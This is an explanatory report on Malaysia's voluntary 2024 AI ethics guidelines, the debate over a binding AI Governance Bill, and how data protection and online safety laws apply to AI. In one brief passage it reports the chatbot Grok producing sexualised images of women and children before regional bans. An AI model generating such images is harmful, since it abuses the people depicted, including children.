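# Malaysia's voluntary AI guidelines and the debate over a binding AI law

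## What the 2024 guidelines ask and why they were made voluntary

Malaysia has no law written specifically for artificial intelligence. On 20 September 2024, the Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation (MOSTI) published the National Guidelines on AI Governance and Ethics (AIGE), a document of about 135 pages. The ministry asks everyone who builds, regulates or uses AI to follow seven principles, including fairness, transparency and accountability, but nobody is legally required to do so. Ministers described the AIGE as a first step towards law. The Ministry of Digital has since begun drafting an AI Governance Bill, and the debate is largely about whether voluntary rules were a sensible place to start and how much a binding law should add.

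### Origins and contents

The guidelines grew out of the National AI Roadmap 2021–2025, a strategy for bringing AI into different sectors of the economy, which MOSTI launched in August 2022. The roadmap already contained the seven principles, which were Malaysia's response to the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI that UNESCO's 193 member states had adopted in 2021. According to MOSTI's *The National Guidelines on AI Governance & Ethics*, two action plans followed from the roadmap, one to write national guidelines and the other to build responsible AI practice into institutions.

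In 2021 and 2022, MOSTI surveyed 800 people from government, industry and associations about AI in the Klang Valley, the urban region around Kuala Lumpur. About 84% disagreed that AI systems were secure, and 92% disagreed with a statement about reviewing and updating AI policies and regulations. MOSTI lists preparing guidelines as its response to the second result.

The seven principles, in the ministry's main definitions, come to this:

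| Principle | What MOSTI asks for |
|---|---|
| Fairness | Design that avoids bias or discrimination, with attention to age, gender, religion and ethnicity |
| Reliability, safety and control | Robust testing, fail-safe behaviour and ultimate human control, above all where life is at stake |
| Privacy and security | Consent, where necessary, before using personal data, and protection of that data throughout a system's life |
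| Inclusiveness | Benefits for everyone, tools that suit vulnerable groups, diversity among developers |
| Transparency | Disclosure that AI is taking part in a decision, of its purpose and its training data, and a way to challenge the result |
| Accountability | Developers, owners of models and other participants answer for a system's success or failure |
| Pursuit of human benefit and happiness | Respect for human-centred values, human oversight, no malicious use |

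These definitions are loose, as MOSTI more or less admits. The ministry promises operational definitions later, as the country gains experience with AI, and accepts that each group may interpret the principles according to its own sector. A company that wants to comply in good faith would first have to work out what compliance means. The text also contains passages that appear to be reviewers' comments left in the document. In one, the writer objects that the principles change meaning from section to section and suggests explaining each of them once, in one place.

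Most of the document is advice for three audiences. Part A is for end users, the individuals and organisations that use AI products. It combines simple dos and don'ts (protect personal data, avoid relying solely on AI) with a list of consumer rights. Part B is for policymakers. In it, MOSTI recommends setting up an AI governance system, which means checking that it fits existing law, assigning responsibilities, running audits and tracking performance. A sample checklist gives some of the detail, such as audits of training data and protection for whistleblowers under fairness.

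Part C, for developers, designers, technology providers and suppliers, is the most technical. It suggests measures and software tools for each stage of an AI system's life, from design and data collection through testing and deployment to monitoring. MOSTI wants developers to build in an emergency shut-off, analyse the risks, and keep records of their data sources, model design and ethical considerations. An organisation can belong to more than one of the three groups. For example, a bank that writes its own AI policy, builds a chatbot and buys a fraud detector would have reason to read the guidelines in full.

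### What "voluntary" means in the text

MOSTI describes the guidelines in the introduction as voluntary for everyone they address, and adds in a later section on codes of ethics that such principles are not binding unless they become part of legislation. The fullest statement is in Section 2.7, where the ministry says it hopes that developers and deployers of AI (roughly, those who build systems and those who put them to use) will adopt the seven principles voluntarily "alongside existing laws". It sees this as a form of self-governance, and also wants them to use assurance techniques to assess and audit their systems.

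The guidelines' principles and audits are optional, but the Federal Constitution and every statute in force still apply to companies that use AI. MOSTI lists about twenty statutes that it considers relevant, from the Personal Data Protection Act 2010 to the Telemedicine Act 1997. An organisation that adopts the guidelines largely assesses itself. It also chooses its own measures, since the ministry offers toolkits only as examples and states that it neither mandates nor endorses them. MOSTI proposes an independent advisory agency that could monitor compliance with ethical standards, but says a feasibility study must come first.

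In Part C, MOSTI imagines a contractor whose client has specified an AI system and whose contract does not mention responsible AI. The ministry advises the contractor to educate the client, negotiate for clauses on ethics and transparency, and meanwhile set an example in-house, but concedes that this is difficult. Because the AIGE is voluntary, a small supplier in this position has to persuade the client, whereas under a binding standard it could say that the law requires responsible AI.

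Part A is harder to reconcile with voluntary status. MOSTI introduces it as guidance that all users will adopt voluntarily, but its nine points on consumer rights are worded as obligations. Consumers "must" have the right to object, receive an explanation, have their personal data deleted, and deal with a human instead of an AI. They must also have the right to redress and compensation, to go to court as a group, and to complain to a supervisory authority. Developers and deployers "must" establish systems that make these rights available.

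MOSTI's examples of ethical problems include disputes over unexplained refusals of credit. If a bank's algorithm rejects a loan application and the bank will not say why, Part A of the AIGE entitles the applicant to an explanation and a conversation with a person. But the AIGE designates no authority to hear her complaint and sets no procedure, deadline or penalty. A bank that ignores her breaches no duty created by the AIGE, so any claim she has must come from another law.

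These rights are most likely meant as a request to lawmakers. MOSTI presents them as a foundation for how government and enforcement agencies should approach AI, and follows them with tentative policy proposals such as compulsory disclosure and liability for harmful content. In his foreword, Deputy Prime Minister Fadillah Yusof writes that policymakers must pass laws and regulations providing several of the same rights. Read this way, Part A is consistent with the rest of the document. It is still odd in a guide for the general public, because readers could easily think they already have these rights.

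### The ministry's case for starting without a law

MOSTI makes the general argument in section B3.1, where it observes that ethical debate often comes before legal regulation. Where AI creates risks that need managing, a government can introduce an ethical framework before regulation or in place of it. The framework supplies values for judging a system, which the ministry believes makes it possible to hold developers and deployers accountable for unethical conduct.

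Section B3.1 leaves open whether the framework is meant to prepare people for a law or take the place of one, though in section B2.3 the ministry expects the federal government to develop an AI law or amend existing ones. Accountability under the AIGE is also limited. Because the AIGE creates no legal duty, a developer who ignores it can face public criticism, lost business or, if the client agreed to the right clauses, a contract dispute, but cannot be fined under it.

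MOSTI gives a more specific reason in section B2.3, which is that guidelines are easier to adapt than statutes, although statutes are enforceable and carry sanctions. It calls the AIGE a living document and says the next version will deal with the risks of generative AI, including intellectual property. The argument is persuasive for a technology that changes this fast, provided that the ministry keeps revising the text.

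Another argument for voluntary guidelines is that sectors differ. In its launch statement, MOSTI (2024) argued that the best way to monitor AI is to tailor monitoring to each sector and industry, and it welcomed guidelines that industries write for themselves. The AIGE also recommends separate guidelines for government, the private sector and the public because their duties differ. This seems right, but it supports sector-specific rules, which can be binding.

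The AIGE emphasises competitiveness throughout. One of its five objectives is to maximise the benefits of AI for productivity, growth and competitiveness, and MOSTI supports a risk-based approach (heavier requirements for more dangerous uses) partly because alignment with other countries would help Malaysia compete. This argument, too, favours compatible rules at least as much as voluntary ones, and elsewhere in the AIGE the ministry argues for regulation. The developed argument that a law would do harm comes from the minister rather than the AIGE.

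### What the science minister said, 2023 to 2025

Chang Lih Kang, the minister responsible for MOSTI, spoke about the guidelines repeatedly, both while his ministry was preparing them and after it published them. In October 2023 he said that the coming code of ethics would form the basis of AI regulation in Malaysia, and that MOSTI was also examining the need for a legal framework and an AI Act. He called standards and legislation complementary, and warned that relying on law alone would slow innovation, according to Bernama's *Mosti Developing Code Of Ethics, Governance For Ai, Expected To Be Ready* (2023). This is a fairly modest claim, since hardly anyone proposes regulating AI only by law.

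By the end of the year he had become both more supportive of regulation and more cautious about making it strict. In The Star's *An eye on AI* (2023) he called regulation "the end goal" and the code of ethics its beginning, but he also said that strict regulation discourages innovators and businesses from taking risks. TechNode Global (2023) reported that he gave another reason for acting quickly, which was that no guidelines or regulations existed to ensure the ethical use of AI across all sectors. He then expected to present the framework in the first quarter of 2024, but it was delayed by about half a year. Shortly before publication, TechNode Global quoted him as saying that the text was not legally binding and would show industry the dos and don'ts of adopting AI.

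At the launch, reporters asked him why the government had not made the guidelines law. According to Bernama's *AIGE to Serve as Initial Reference for Industries, AI Players* (2024), he replied that existing laws were adequate for the activities in question, but that AI was advancing so fast that everyone needed a common reference. He wanted industry to treat the AIGE as a discipline before the government introduced new laws, and hoped that parts of it would eventually become law, though this might take time.

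It is unclear how existing laws could be adequate given the gap he had described less than a year earlier. He may have meant that the statutes already covered problems such as fraud and misuse of data, but that nothing set a shared ethical standard. The two statements would then be consistent, and the AIGE would supplement a legal system that he considered sufficient for the time being. That would weaken the case for hurrying towards a new Act.

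In May 2025, amid warnings about scammers who use AI, the science minister was asked again about an AI law. He said there was no clear time frame for one, although the eventual goal was still to turn the guidelines into enforceable law (Malay Mail, *Science minister says no AI law for now*, 2025). Until then, the Communications and Multimedia Act and the Penal Code applied. The Vibes' *AI Governance Guidelines set as interim regulatory reference* (2025) reports similar comments from him.

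Chang added that MOSTI had consulted industry and that all the parties involved had agreed to follow the AIGE. If true, this would be the best available evidence that voluntary rules were working, but neither Malay Mail nor The Vibes names a company, says how many took part or describes any check on whether they complied. The agreement would also cover only those MOSTI consulted, not everyone who develops or uses AI in Malaysia.

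Over these nineteen months, the goal remained a binding law, but its expected date moved later. Chang never said the guidelines would be enough without a law, and he never gave a deadline for one.

### Reasons and remedies from outside government

Commentators offered their own reasons, separate from the government's. Tengku Mohd Tengku Sembok, a computer scientist at the International Islamic University Malaysia, told The Star that getting a law through Parliament takes time, so it was prudent to write a code first and let organisations practise. Chang acknowledged at the launch that legislation might be slow, but he did not give this as his reason for choosing guidelines. Tengku Mohd also wanted a law to follow the code, covering digital systems in general, with or without AI, and a professional board like the one that oversees engineers.

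The cybersecurity consultant Fong Choong Fook argued in The Star's *Expert*, published the day after the launch, that AI was still too fluid for anyone to write its ethics into law, and that a country just beginning to use it had a good opportunity to instil ethics from the start. MOSTI makes the milder claim that guidelines adapt more easily than statutes, which does not imply that a statute would be very difficult to write.

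In the same article, Azree Nazri, of Universiti Putra Malaysia and president of the Artificial Intelligence Society Malaysia, suggested making voluntary rules more effective by offering tax breaks, grants and recognition programmes to companies that adopt the AIGE's standards. He worried that limiting the AIGE to government entities would reduce its impact, because private companies do most of the AI development.

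The AIGE is written for companies as well as government. Part C is for developers and suppliers, and its worked cases come from four companies, including the energy group Petronas and the telecommunications firm TIME dotCom. Even the part for policymakers covers industry associations and individual companies that set policy for their own supply chains. MOSTI said in its launch statement that this category was not confined to the government sector.

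The proposal still holds after this correction, because private companies are within the AIGE's scope but have no obligation to follow it, and money could plausibly motivate them. However, a government can hardly give a tax break for compliance without finding out who complies. It would need settled definitions of the seven principles and some outside check on companies' claims, and the AIGE provides neither. Recognition would be cheaper, but would run into the same problem once a certified company turned out to be ignoring the principles. Chang mentions no incentives in the reports of his remarks at the launch and in May 2025.

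### Two ministries and an AI office

MOSTI wrote the AIGE but shares responsibility for AI policy with the Ministry of Digital under Gobind Singh Deo. The Ministry of Digital oversees the department that enforces the Personal Data Protection Act, and in 2024 it was also preparing a bill on data sharing between public agencies. Gobind welcomed the AIGE at its launch, telling Bernama that it matched the work of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, on a common approach to AI. He also said it would help Malaysia as ASEAN's chair in 2025 and could strengthen existing laws on cybersecurity and data protection.

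At the same event, Chang announced that the government planned to establish an AI office in November 2024. The National AI Office (NAIO) belongs to the Ministry of Digital. In June 2026, The Star's *Gobind* (2026) reported that NAIO would be "institutionalised" on 28 July as the agency that develops policy on AI governance. It was already operating by 10 July, when it issued the consultation paper for the AI Governance Bill.

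The Ministry of Digital is now drafting the Bill, which Gobind expects to reach Parliament by the first quarter of 2027 at the latest, according to The Star's *AI Governance Bill expected to be tabled in Parliament by Q1 2027* (2026). Gobind also spoke for the Bill in Parliament in November 2026. He said the government was developing a Malaysia AI Safety Institute to research, test and assess the risks of AI, as Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026) reported. Chang was speaking for a different ministry when he said in May 2025 that there was no time frame for a law.

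## The case for enforceable rules

The main argument against relying on voluntary rules is that a company that takes the AIGE seriously has to pay for audits, testing and staff to handle complaints, yet nobody checks whether it has done so. MOSTI accepts this argument. It warns in section B2.3 that without regulation the market might prefer the cheapest solutions to the most ethical or beneficial ones, although it praises guidelines for their flexibility three pages later.

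The ministry does not explain how this would happen, but an example shows how it could. Suppose two firms sell software that ranks job applicants. One pays to test whether its product ranks older people or ethnic minorities unfairly low, while the other skips the test and charges less. An employer can compare the prices but probably not the fairness, and the applicants who lose out do not choose the software. The careful firm therefore loses business by following the guidelines. If the law required both firms to run the test, and someone checked that they did, the careful firm would not have this disadvantage.

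This reasoning applies to only part of the AIGE. Firms already have commercial reasons to make their products reliable and secure, so they would do a fair amount of that work anyway. The argument is strongest for measures that mostly benefit someone other than the buyer, such as bias audits, explanations for rejected applicants and compensation. It also depends on enforcement, because a statute that nobody enforced would leave firms' incentives roughly as they are.

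### The ministry's arguments for regulation

MOSTI also argues that rules can require transparency and regular audits for bias, help prevent mass surveillance and automated cyberattacks, and encourage innovation by making legal requirements clear. It adds that a country will struggle to compete if it leaves AI unregulated while others regulate it. In Part C, it lists the lack of a regulatory framework as a barrier to AI adoption, alongside poor infrastructure and a shortage of skills. Chang, by contrast, warns that strict regulation discourages risk-taking, although the two views are compatible if the rules are clear and fairly light.

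The ministry asserts that incidents of misuse have "skyrocketed" because of a lack of regulation, but gives no figures there. AI use has also grown enormously, which would lead to more incidents under almost any legal regime.

Part B also reproduces the risk categories of the European Union's 2024 AI Act. Under that scheme, governments must prohibit systems that threaten people, such as social scoring, and heavily regulate AI in areas like employment and education. MOSTI supports a risk-based approach but doesn't say how closely Malaysia should follow the European one. Malaysia would need a statute to prohibit any AI system, because compliance with the guidelines is voluntary.

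The independent advisory agency that MOSTI proposes would not fill this gap. In section B4.0, the ministry suggests that the agency could mediate between developers and the public and intervene when necessary. It does not explain what intervening would involve or mention any power to demand documents, stop a system or impose a fine. The agency would also advise on using AI to make Malaysia more competitive, which could conflict with policing the companies expected to achieve this.

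### What the stakeholder survey measured

The AIGE's survey of 2021 and 2022 looks at first like strong public support for regulation. MOSTI put four statements to respondents and reported how many disagreed:

| Statement | Disagreed | Response that MOSTI lists |
|---|---|---|
| "AI applications/systems are secured" | 84% | Introduce the seven principles |
| "Safeguarded transparency in protecting the privacy of users and consumers" | 84% | Introduce the seven principles |
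| "Dedicated task force/committee for planning, implementing and managing AI initiatives" | 87% | Establish an AI governance structure |
| "Study, review and update related AI policies and regulations to accelerate AI development" | 92% | Prepare guidelines |

Only the first of these four statements is a claim that someone could clearly agree or disagree with. A respondent who disagreed with "dedicated task force" may have meant that Malaysia had none, or that it did not need one. Judging by its responses, the ministry seems to have assumed the former, which is the more natural reading. Even then, the 92% were answering a statement about updating regulations to speed up AI development, which is a poor measure of demand for restrictions. None of the four statements was about whether rules should be binding.

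The sample is also limited. Apparently 250 of the 800 respondents were government staff, and nobody outside the Klang Valley took part. MOSTI published the results without explaining how it chose the respondents, and it does not list ordinary consumers as a group. The survey is reasonable evidence that officials and businesspeople around the capital had little confidence in AI security before generative AI became widespread, but it provides little support for either a binding law or a voluntary code.

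### Nobody has measured compliance

A better test would be whether companies follow the guidelines. Nobody appears to have published a count of those that do, and Chang gave no figures when saying that industry had agreed to comply. This is partly because the AIGE does not require companies to register, report or submit their audits to anyone, so the ministry has nothing to count. The Bill may help slightly, since Gobind told Parliament that it would introduce a mechanism for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua. That would produce data on failures, but not on how many firms follow the principles.

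Business surveys offer indirect evidence. TechEdt's *Malaysian MSMEs accelerate AI adoption but skills gap threatens progress* describes a survey of micro, small and medium enterprises in which 30% of those already using AI had no guidelines for it. The other 70% had some guidelines, but these may not resemble the AIGE. In the same survey, 68% of businesses wanted strong government regulation of AI in business. This is consistent with careful firms fearing that less careful rivals would undercut them, although some respondents may only have wanted protection from the companies that sell them AI.

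Larger firms may be doing better. In PwC's *AI Leadership Maturity Assessment*, nearly a third of Malaysian respondents, all business leaders, were at the stage where organisations actively address the ethical implications of AI, and another 6% were at the most advanced stage. But most respondents had attended PwC's conference on AI leadership, so they were probably more interested in the subject than the average executive. Neither survey measures compliance with the AIGE.

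The claim that voluntary rules have failed in Malaysia is therefore a plausible prediction based on incentives rather than an empirical finding, and the government's confidence in the rules is no better supported.

### The school case

Much of the public argument has been about crimes committed with AI, particularly one case in Johor. On 8 April 2025 police there arrested a 16-year-old student from Kulai, alleging that he had taken photographs from social media, used AI to put the victims' faces onto nude bodies, and sold the results for RM2 each, less than half a US dollar. Police had received eight reports by then, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Teen nabbed for creating, selling AI-generated nude images of women* (2025). By mid-April they had received 29 and identified 38 people affected, some as young as 12, according to Malay Mail (2025).

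His school, Foon Yew High School, expelled him and admitted it had been slow to act, as Malay Mail's *Kulai school says expelled student in deepfake porn scandal, admits slow action* (2025) reported. A magistrate also remanded a 19-year-old suspect. Police investigated both teenagers under the Sexual Offences Against Children Act 2017 and the Communications and Multimedia Act 1998, according to Free Malaysia Today's *2 teens remanded over AI-generated nude images in Johor* (2025).

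The younger suspect at first admitted in court only to possessing pornographic material, an offence under the Penal Code. A later investigation by the news site Malaysiakini, carried in Pulitzer Center's *Deepfake Child Sexual Abuse* (2026), gives his age as 17. He eventually pleaded guilty to the possession charge and to charges of producing child sexual abuse material and preparing to produce it. The court placed him on a two-year good behaviour bond supervised by the welfare department.

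All three offences predate the AIGE, so the case is weak evidence that Malaysia needs new offences, at least where the victims are children. The problems were mostly practical, and an AI law would not have solved any of them directly. Victims told Malaysiakini that police had asked them to return to the station to identify themselves, and then to file separate reports according to the addresses on their identity cards, even though some were working or studying abroad. The defendant's lawyer said that the prosecution's case included only two of the victims, and that his client had received most of the images from anonymous people online. Deputy Communications Minister Teo Nie Ching, who is also the local MP, called for stricter digital safety protocols in schools and criticised how schools respond to complaints, according to The Star TV's *Teo* (2025).

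A binding law might have prevented some of the harm from deepfake nudes if it had required the makers of image tools to block requests for them. But Malaysiakini's investigation found tools that make these images easily available through the messaging app Telegram, and their anonymous operators are unlikely to obey Malaysian law. Governments can enforce rules more easily against large companies. In December 2025 Grok, the chatbot built into the social media platform X, was producing sexualised pictures of women and children. Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines blocked it, then lifted their bans weeks after X agreed to stronger controls, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Deepfake nudes inflict real harm despite being fake*.

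Malaysia managed this without an AI law, but only after the pictures had spread. A binding rule could require the controls before release. Gobind has similarly described the Bill as a "preventive layer" on top of existing laws (The Star, *Proposed AI Governance Bill to curb deepfakes and synthetic content, says Gobind*, 2026).

### What the lawyers asked for

A month after the arrest, three lawyers made the case for legislation in Free Malaysia Today's *Lawyers urge AI legislation alongside reforms to existing laws*. The most careful of them, Sarah Yong, who chaired the Malaysian Bar's cyber and privacy laws committee, said an AI law should provide remedies for both criminal and civil liability but might not be enough without comprehensive amendments to existing laws, regulations and standards. She said lawmakers should also ask whether existing law can already deal with the damage or whether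 there is a loophole to fill. She thought applying the Communications and Multimedia Act to obscene, false or menacing AI content might be enough for the time being, and she named three other statutes that could cover sexual material.

Kitson Foong went further and wanted an AI Act that would define AI-generated content, require watermarks on artificial images and videos, and criminalise malicious uses such as deepfake nudes and fake news. The school case suggests that criminalising malicious uses would be partly redundant. Watermarks would help honest users more than they would hinder dishonest ones. Controversies in the news at the time included several published images of the Malaysian flag that contained errors. A watermark would have shown readers that the flag was AI-generated, but someone would still have had to notice the errors.

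Foong's better point was about liability. He asked whether the developer, the user or the platform pays when AI content ruins someone's life. The sentence in the school case, a good behaviour bond, does nothing to compensate the victims. They might sue the teenager, but his lawyer said he came from a poor family. A clear rule on when the maker of a tool is liable would give victims a defendant more able to pay, and give the maker a financial reason to prevent misuse. Such a rule would provide the civil half of what Yong wanted, which existing criminal law cannot do.

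The third lawyer, Philip Koh, called the AIGE and the AI roadmap "soft laws" that prepared for legislation. He wanted specific civil and criminal laws on how people design, deploy and use AI, provided those laws did not stifle innovation.

### Harms that are not crimes

The case for a new law is stronger when nobody has committed a crime. A welfare agency whose software wrongly rejects poor applicants may have acted in good faith and broken no criminal law. The applicants would still need to know that software made the decision and to have somewhere to challenge it.

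Naidu and kristin (2025) focus on such systems in a policy paper from the Sinar Project, a Malaysian civic technology group, with contributors from several other civil society organisations. They object that the AIGE does not require anyone to disclose risk assessments or commission independent audits before deploying AI. They are especially worried about the state, because the PDPA does not bind government bodies. They cite, for example, the home ministry's announced use of machine learning on 1.2 million criminal records, which they regard as predictive policing and expect to reinforce past bias.

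They propose mandatory impact assessments and an independent oversight body with the power to approve, restrict or ban high-risk systems. A public registry would list the government's high-risk AI systems, with each one's purpose, developer, risk level and safeguards, including whether people can contest its decisions. These measures would give the rejected welfare applicant much more recourse than MOSTI's advisory agency could, because she could look up the system and appeal to the oversight body, which could examine the agency's impact assessment.

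Private companies would face lighter duties. Firms that run high-risk AI, or supply AI to the government, would assess themselves every year and file the results with a regulator. The AIGE also relies on self-assessment, but under this proposal a regulator could audit the results and would know which firms had not filed. Naidu and kristin also want consumer law to presume that businesses are liable for harm from AI and to place the burden of proof on them, because victims can rarely examine the system that harmed them.

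Other parts of the plan lack detail. It includes a tracker to follow complaints and redress, but there is much more detail on why people need remedies than on how the tracker would work. There is also no estimate of what the new bodies would cost. The claim that voluntary ethics "underperform" is based on general research about AI ethics, not on a named Malaysian company that ignored the AIGE. The plan's examples do show that public bodies are using AI in sensitive areas where a mistake could go unchallenged, which is a good reason for binding duties even without proof that the guidelines have failed.

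MOSTI's remaining argument is that statutes are harder to adapt than guidelines. Participants in an expert roundtable summarised in NUS's *Malaysia's Advancing AI Governance* (2026) stressed that Malaysia needs a framework that evolves with technology and society. Parliament could address much of this concern by putting duties and powers in an Act and leaving technical standards to regulations that a minister can update.

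### Voluntary rules elsewhere in Southeast Asia

*Comparison of voluntary AI ethics/governance frameworks in Southeast Asia*, a 2025 paper by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, covers the frameworks of Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore and ASEAN. It classes all except Indonesia's as voluntary and not directly enforceable. Singapore's differs from Malaysia's mainly in giving detailed operational guidance to organisations that deploy AI. This could raise compliance by making it easier, but it does nothing about firms that choose not to comply.

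Indonesia issued its AI ethics guidance as a government circular, which is technically non-binding but has a more directive tone and refers to obligations under existing binding laws. The authorities could in theory enforce the circular through those laws, though the Future of Privacy Forum considered direct enforcement unlikely at the time. Malaysia's AIGE is similar in that it also sits alongside existing statutes that carry their own penalties.

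The comparison covers legal status, not how companies behave, so it cannot show whether Indonesia's firmer wording has any effect. It also includes no binding AI law to compare with the voluntary frameworks. Vietnam passed ASEAN's first standalone AI law in December 2025, according to KPMG's *From capacity to capability* (2026). Once Vietnam has enforced it for a few years, researchers could compare how often companies there and in Malaysia test their systems for bias or explain their decisions.

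## What data protection and online safety law already cover

Malaysian ministers often answer calls for an AI law by pointing to existing laws. The voluntary principles in MOSTI's AIGE likewise supplement statutes that already apply to AI. Digital minister Gobind Singh Deo made the argument more fully in Parliament on 22 June 2026. He described what Bernama called a "two-pronged" approach, in which the government uses existing laws to prosecute people who misuse content, while the AI Governance Bill adds prevention and accountability throughout an AI system's life.

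Gobind was answering Wong Shu Qi, an MP who had asked whether the Bill would explicitly address deepfake child abuse material, impersonation and intimate images shared without consent. He said the government could tighten and expand existing laws and assess AI products before their release, but he did not promise new offences.

The two most relevant statutes, the Personal Data Protection Act (PDPA) and the Online Safety Act, already contain preventive duties as well as punishments. Their main weakness is their narrow scope. The PDPA covers personal data in commercial transactions, and the Online Safety Act covers harmful content online, mostly on licensed services, so an AI system can do a lot of damage without breaching either.

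### The 2024 amendments to the PDPA

The PDPA sets rules on matters such as notice, consent and security for businesses that process personal data. The Personal Data Protection (Amendment) Act 2024 strengthened it in several ways. It also renamed the organisations responsible for data "data controllers", as distinct from the "data processors" that handle data on their behalf. The main changes took effect on two dates in 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Signed Personal Data Protection (Amendment) Act 2024 including cybersecurity regulation*:

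| Change | What the law now provides | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties | Up to RM1 million, three years in prison or both for breaching the data protection principles (previously RM300,000 and two years) | 1 April 2025 |
| Data processors | Processors must themselves keep data secure, and face the same penalties if they do not | 1 April 2025 |
| Biometric data | Data from technical processing of physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics counts as sensitive | 1 April 2025 |
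| Breach notification | Controllers must tell the Personal Data Protection Commissioner as soon as practicable, and the people affected if significant harm is likely | 1 June 2025 |
| Data protection officers | Controllers and processors must each appoint at least one | 1 June 2025 |
| Data portability | People can have their data sent to another controller, if the systems and formats allow it | 1 June 2025 |

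The amendments do not mention AI, but some of them affect companies that use it. An AI vendor that screens job applicants on an employer's behalf now has its own legal duty to protect the applicants' data. This duty covers only security, so the vendor would not breach it by ranking applicants unfairly.

The definition of a data breach includes misuse as well as leaks and theft, so a company might have to notify the Commissioner if an employee pasted customer records into a chatbot without permission. Failing to notify the Commissioner is an offence punishable by a fine of up to RM250,000, up to two years in prison, or both. The new section creates no equivalent offence for failing to tell the customers.

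The amendments to the Personal Data Protection Act (PDPA) classify biometric data as sensitive, so a company using facial recognition generally needs explicit consent or another specified justification to process it. They also exclude dead people from the definition of a data subject, so the PDPA does not protect against someone recreating a dead relative's face or voice.

### The guideline on automated decisions

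The PDPA has no specific provisions on automated decisions, as the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia notes in *Launch of Personal Data Protection Guideline for Automated Decision-Making and Profiling*. The Personal Data Protection Department, which enforces the PDPA, has tried to fill this gap with guidance. According to the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners (2025), the department's March 2025 consultation draft proposed giving people the right, subject to exceptions, to refuse to be subject to a significant decision made entirely by a machine, to learn that automated decision-making was in use, and to ask a human to review the result.

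The Commissioner issued the final guideline on 30 April 2026, alongside guidelines on impact assessments and on building data protection into the design of systems. It is not legally binding but indicates how the regulator will judge compliance with the PDPA, according to Hogan Lovells' *Malaysia issues three data protection risk management guides* (2026).

The 2024 amendments do not require companies to assess the impact of high-risk processing. *Automated Decision-Making and Profiling under the PDPA*, from the law firm HHQ, describes this assessment as a legal obligation, but the obligation seems to rest on the new guidelines. Skipping the assessment would probably not be an offence in itself, although the Commissioner might treat it as a sign that the company had neglected a binding duty, such as keeping data secure.

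The guideline covers automated decisions that affect someone's legal rights or significantly affect them in other ways. Rajah & Tann Asia gives credit, employment, health services, university admissions and pricing as examples. An organisation should tell people in writing what kinds of decisions it automates, the reasons for them and the possible consequences, though it can keep trade secrets confidential. People can also withdraw consent to the processing.

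An organisation should also carry out an impact assessment if it expects to process the data of more than 20,000 people, or sensitive or financial data on more than 10,000, as Rahmat Lim & Partners' *PDP Commissioner launches Guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2026) explains. Smaller projects need one if they pose a high risk, and using AI can count as high-risk.

Lawyers disagree about what the guideline covers. In *DPIA, ADMP and DPbD* (2026), HHQ interprets it as covering only decisions that involve AI, which would leave out a bank that automatically rejects everyone below a fixed income. Rajah & Tann Asia describes the guideline as broader, with additional advice for AI. The narrower reading would be a little odd, because a simple rule can be as unfair as a sophisticated model.

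The final version is weaker than the draft on human review. According to Rajah & Tann Asia, it presents using trained staff to check AI decisions, and not relying on AI alone, as best practices that organisations "may wish to consider". The Commissioner said at the launch that one of the guidelines "ensures that we retain human elements" (The Star, *JPDP rolls out new guidelines to strengthen data protection, including AI use*, 2026), but a recommendation cannot ensure this.

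### What the PDPA leaves out

The largest gap in the PDPA is that it does not apply to the federal and state governments, and the 2024 amendments did not change this. *A Legal Analysis of Malaysia's Privacy Law* (Ismail, Ismail et al., 2026) identifies the exclusion of the public sector as a significant gap, along with the limited rights the law gives individuals. The PDPA also does not apply to private organisations when they process data outside commercial transactions. Recording Law's *Malaysia Data Privacy Laws* (2026) lists further exemptions for household use and credit reporting.

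In February 2020 a magistrate's court in Kota Kinabalu began using an AI tool to recommend sentences in drug cases, and in July 2021 the judiciary announced that it would extend such tools to the lower courts of Peninsular Malaysia. The judge enters details such as the offender's age, nationality, occupation and criminal record and the quantity of drugs involved, and the software suggests a sentencing range based on past sentences in Sabah and Sarawak, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Malaysia* (2026).

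The PDPA probably offers a defendant little help here, because sentencing is not a commercial transaction and the law has exemptions for prosecutions and court orders. He can still appeal against the sentence, and the Constitution guarantees equality before the law, but neither safeguard requires anyone to test the tool for bias before a court uses it. The tool's recommendations are not binding. In one reported case, the magistrate imposed a harsher sentence than the tool had recommended, and an appeal court then reduced it without explaining the change.

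### What the Online Safety Act requires

The Online Safety Act 2025 came into force on 1 January 2026. It covers internet services that let users communicate, services that provide content, and the networks that carry them. Its main duties apply only to services in the first two groups that are licensed under the Communications and Multimedia Act. The law treats a messaging or social media service with more than eight million users in Malaysia as licensed, according to The Star's *Online Safety Act comes into force to protect users* (2026). The duties can apply to foreign companies but don't cover private messages or individual users, according to Mayer Brown's *Short Deadlines, Significant Penalties* (2026).

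The Act lists nine categories of harmful content:

- child sexual abuse material
- financial fraud
- obscene content
- indecent content
- threatening, abusive or insulting content that may cause harassment, distress, fear or alarm
- incitement to violence or terrorism
- content that may induce children to harm themselves
- content that may promote hostility among the public or disturb public tranquillity
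- promotion of dangerous drugs

Only child sexual abuse material and financial fraud are "priority" harmful content. If a user reports content as either and the platform agrees, it must immediately hide the content while deciding whether to remove it permanently. For the other seven categories, the platform "may" hide reported content while it decides. The communications minister can change both lists by order, on the recommendation of the regulator, the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC). The government could therefore make sexual deepfakes of adults a priority without passing an AI law or going back to Parliament.

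Licensed platforms must also reduce the risk of exposing users to harmful content, provide ways to report it, protect children and publish an online safety plan. Measures to protect children include controlling personalised recommendation systems. The MCMC can impose a penalty of up to RM10 million on platforms that breach these duties. Ignoring an order to remove content is a separate offence, with a fine of up to RM1 million and up to RM100,000 more for each day the offence continues after conviction.

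The duty to reduce risk depends on measures that the MCMC sets out in codes. The first two codes, on risk mitigation and child protection, took effect on 1 June 2026, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MCMC issues Risk Mitigation Code and Child Protection Code* (2026). The Act's main preventive duty therefore had little specific content for its first five months.

### Standalone AI tools and the Grok case

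The Act's main duties probably don't apply to a standalone chatbot or image generator, because a person talking to a chatbot is not communicating with another user. The tool might still count as a service that provides content, but its operator would owe these duties only if it held a licence, and the eight-million-user licensing rule covers messaging and social media. A licensed platform with a built-in chatbot, however, must reduce users' exposure to harmful content on its service, including AI-generated content.

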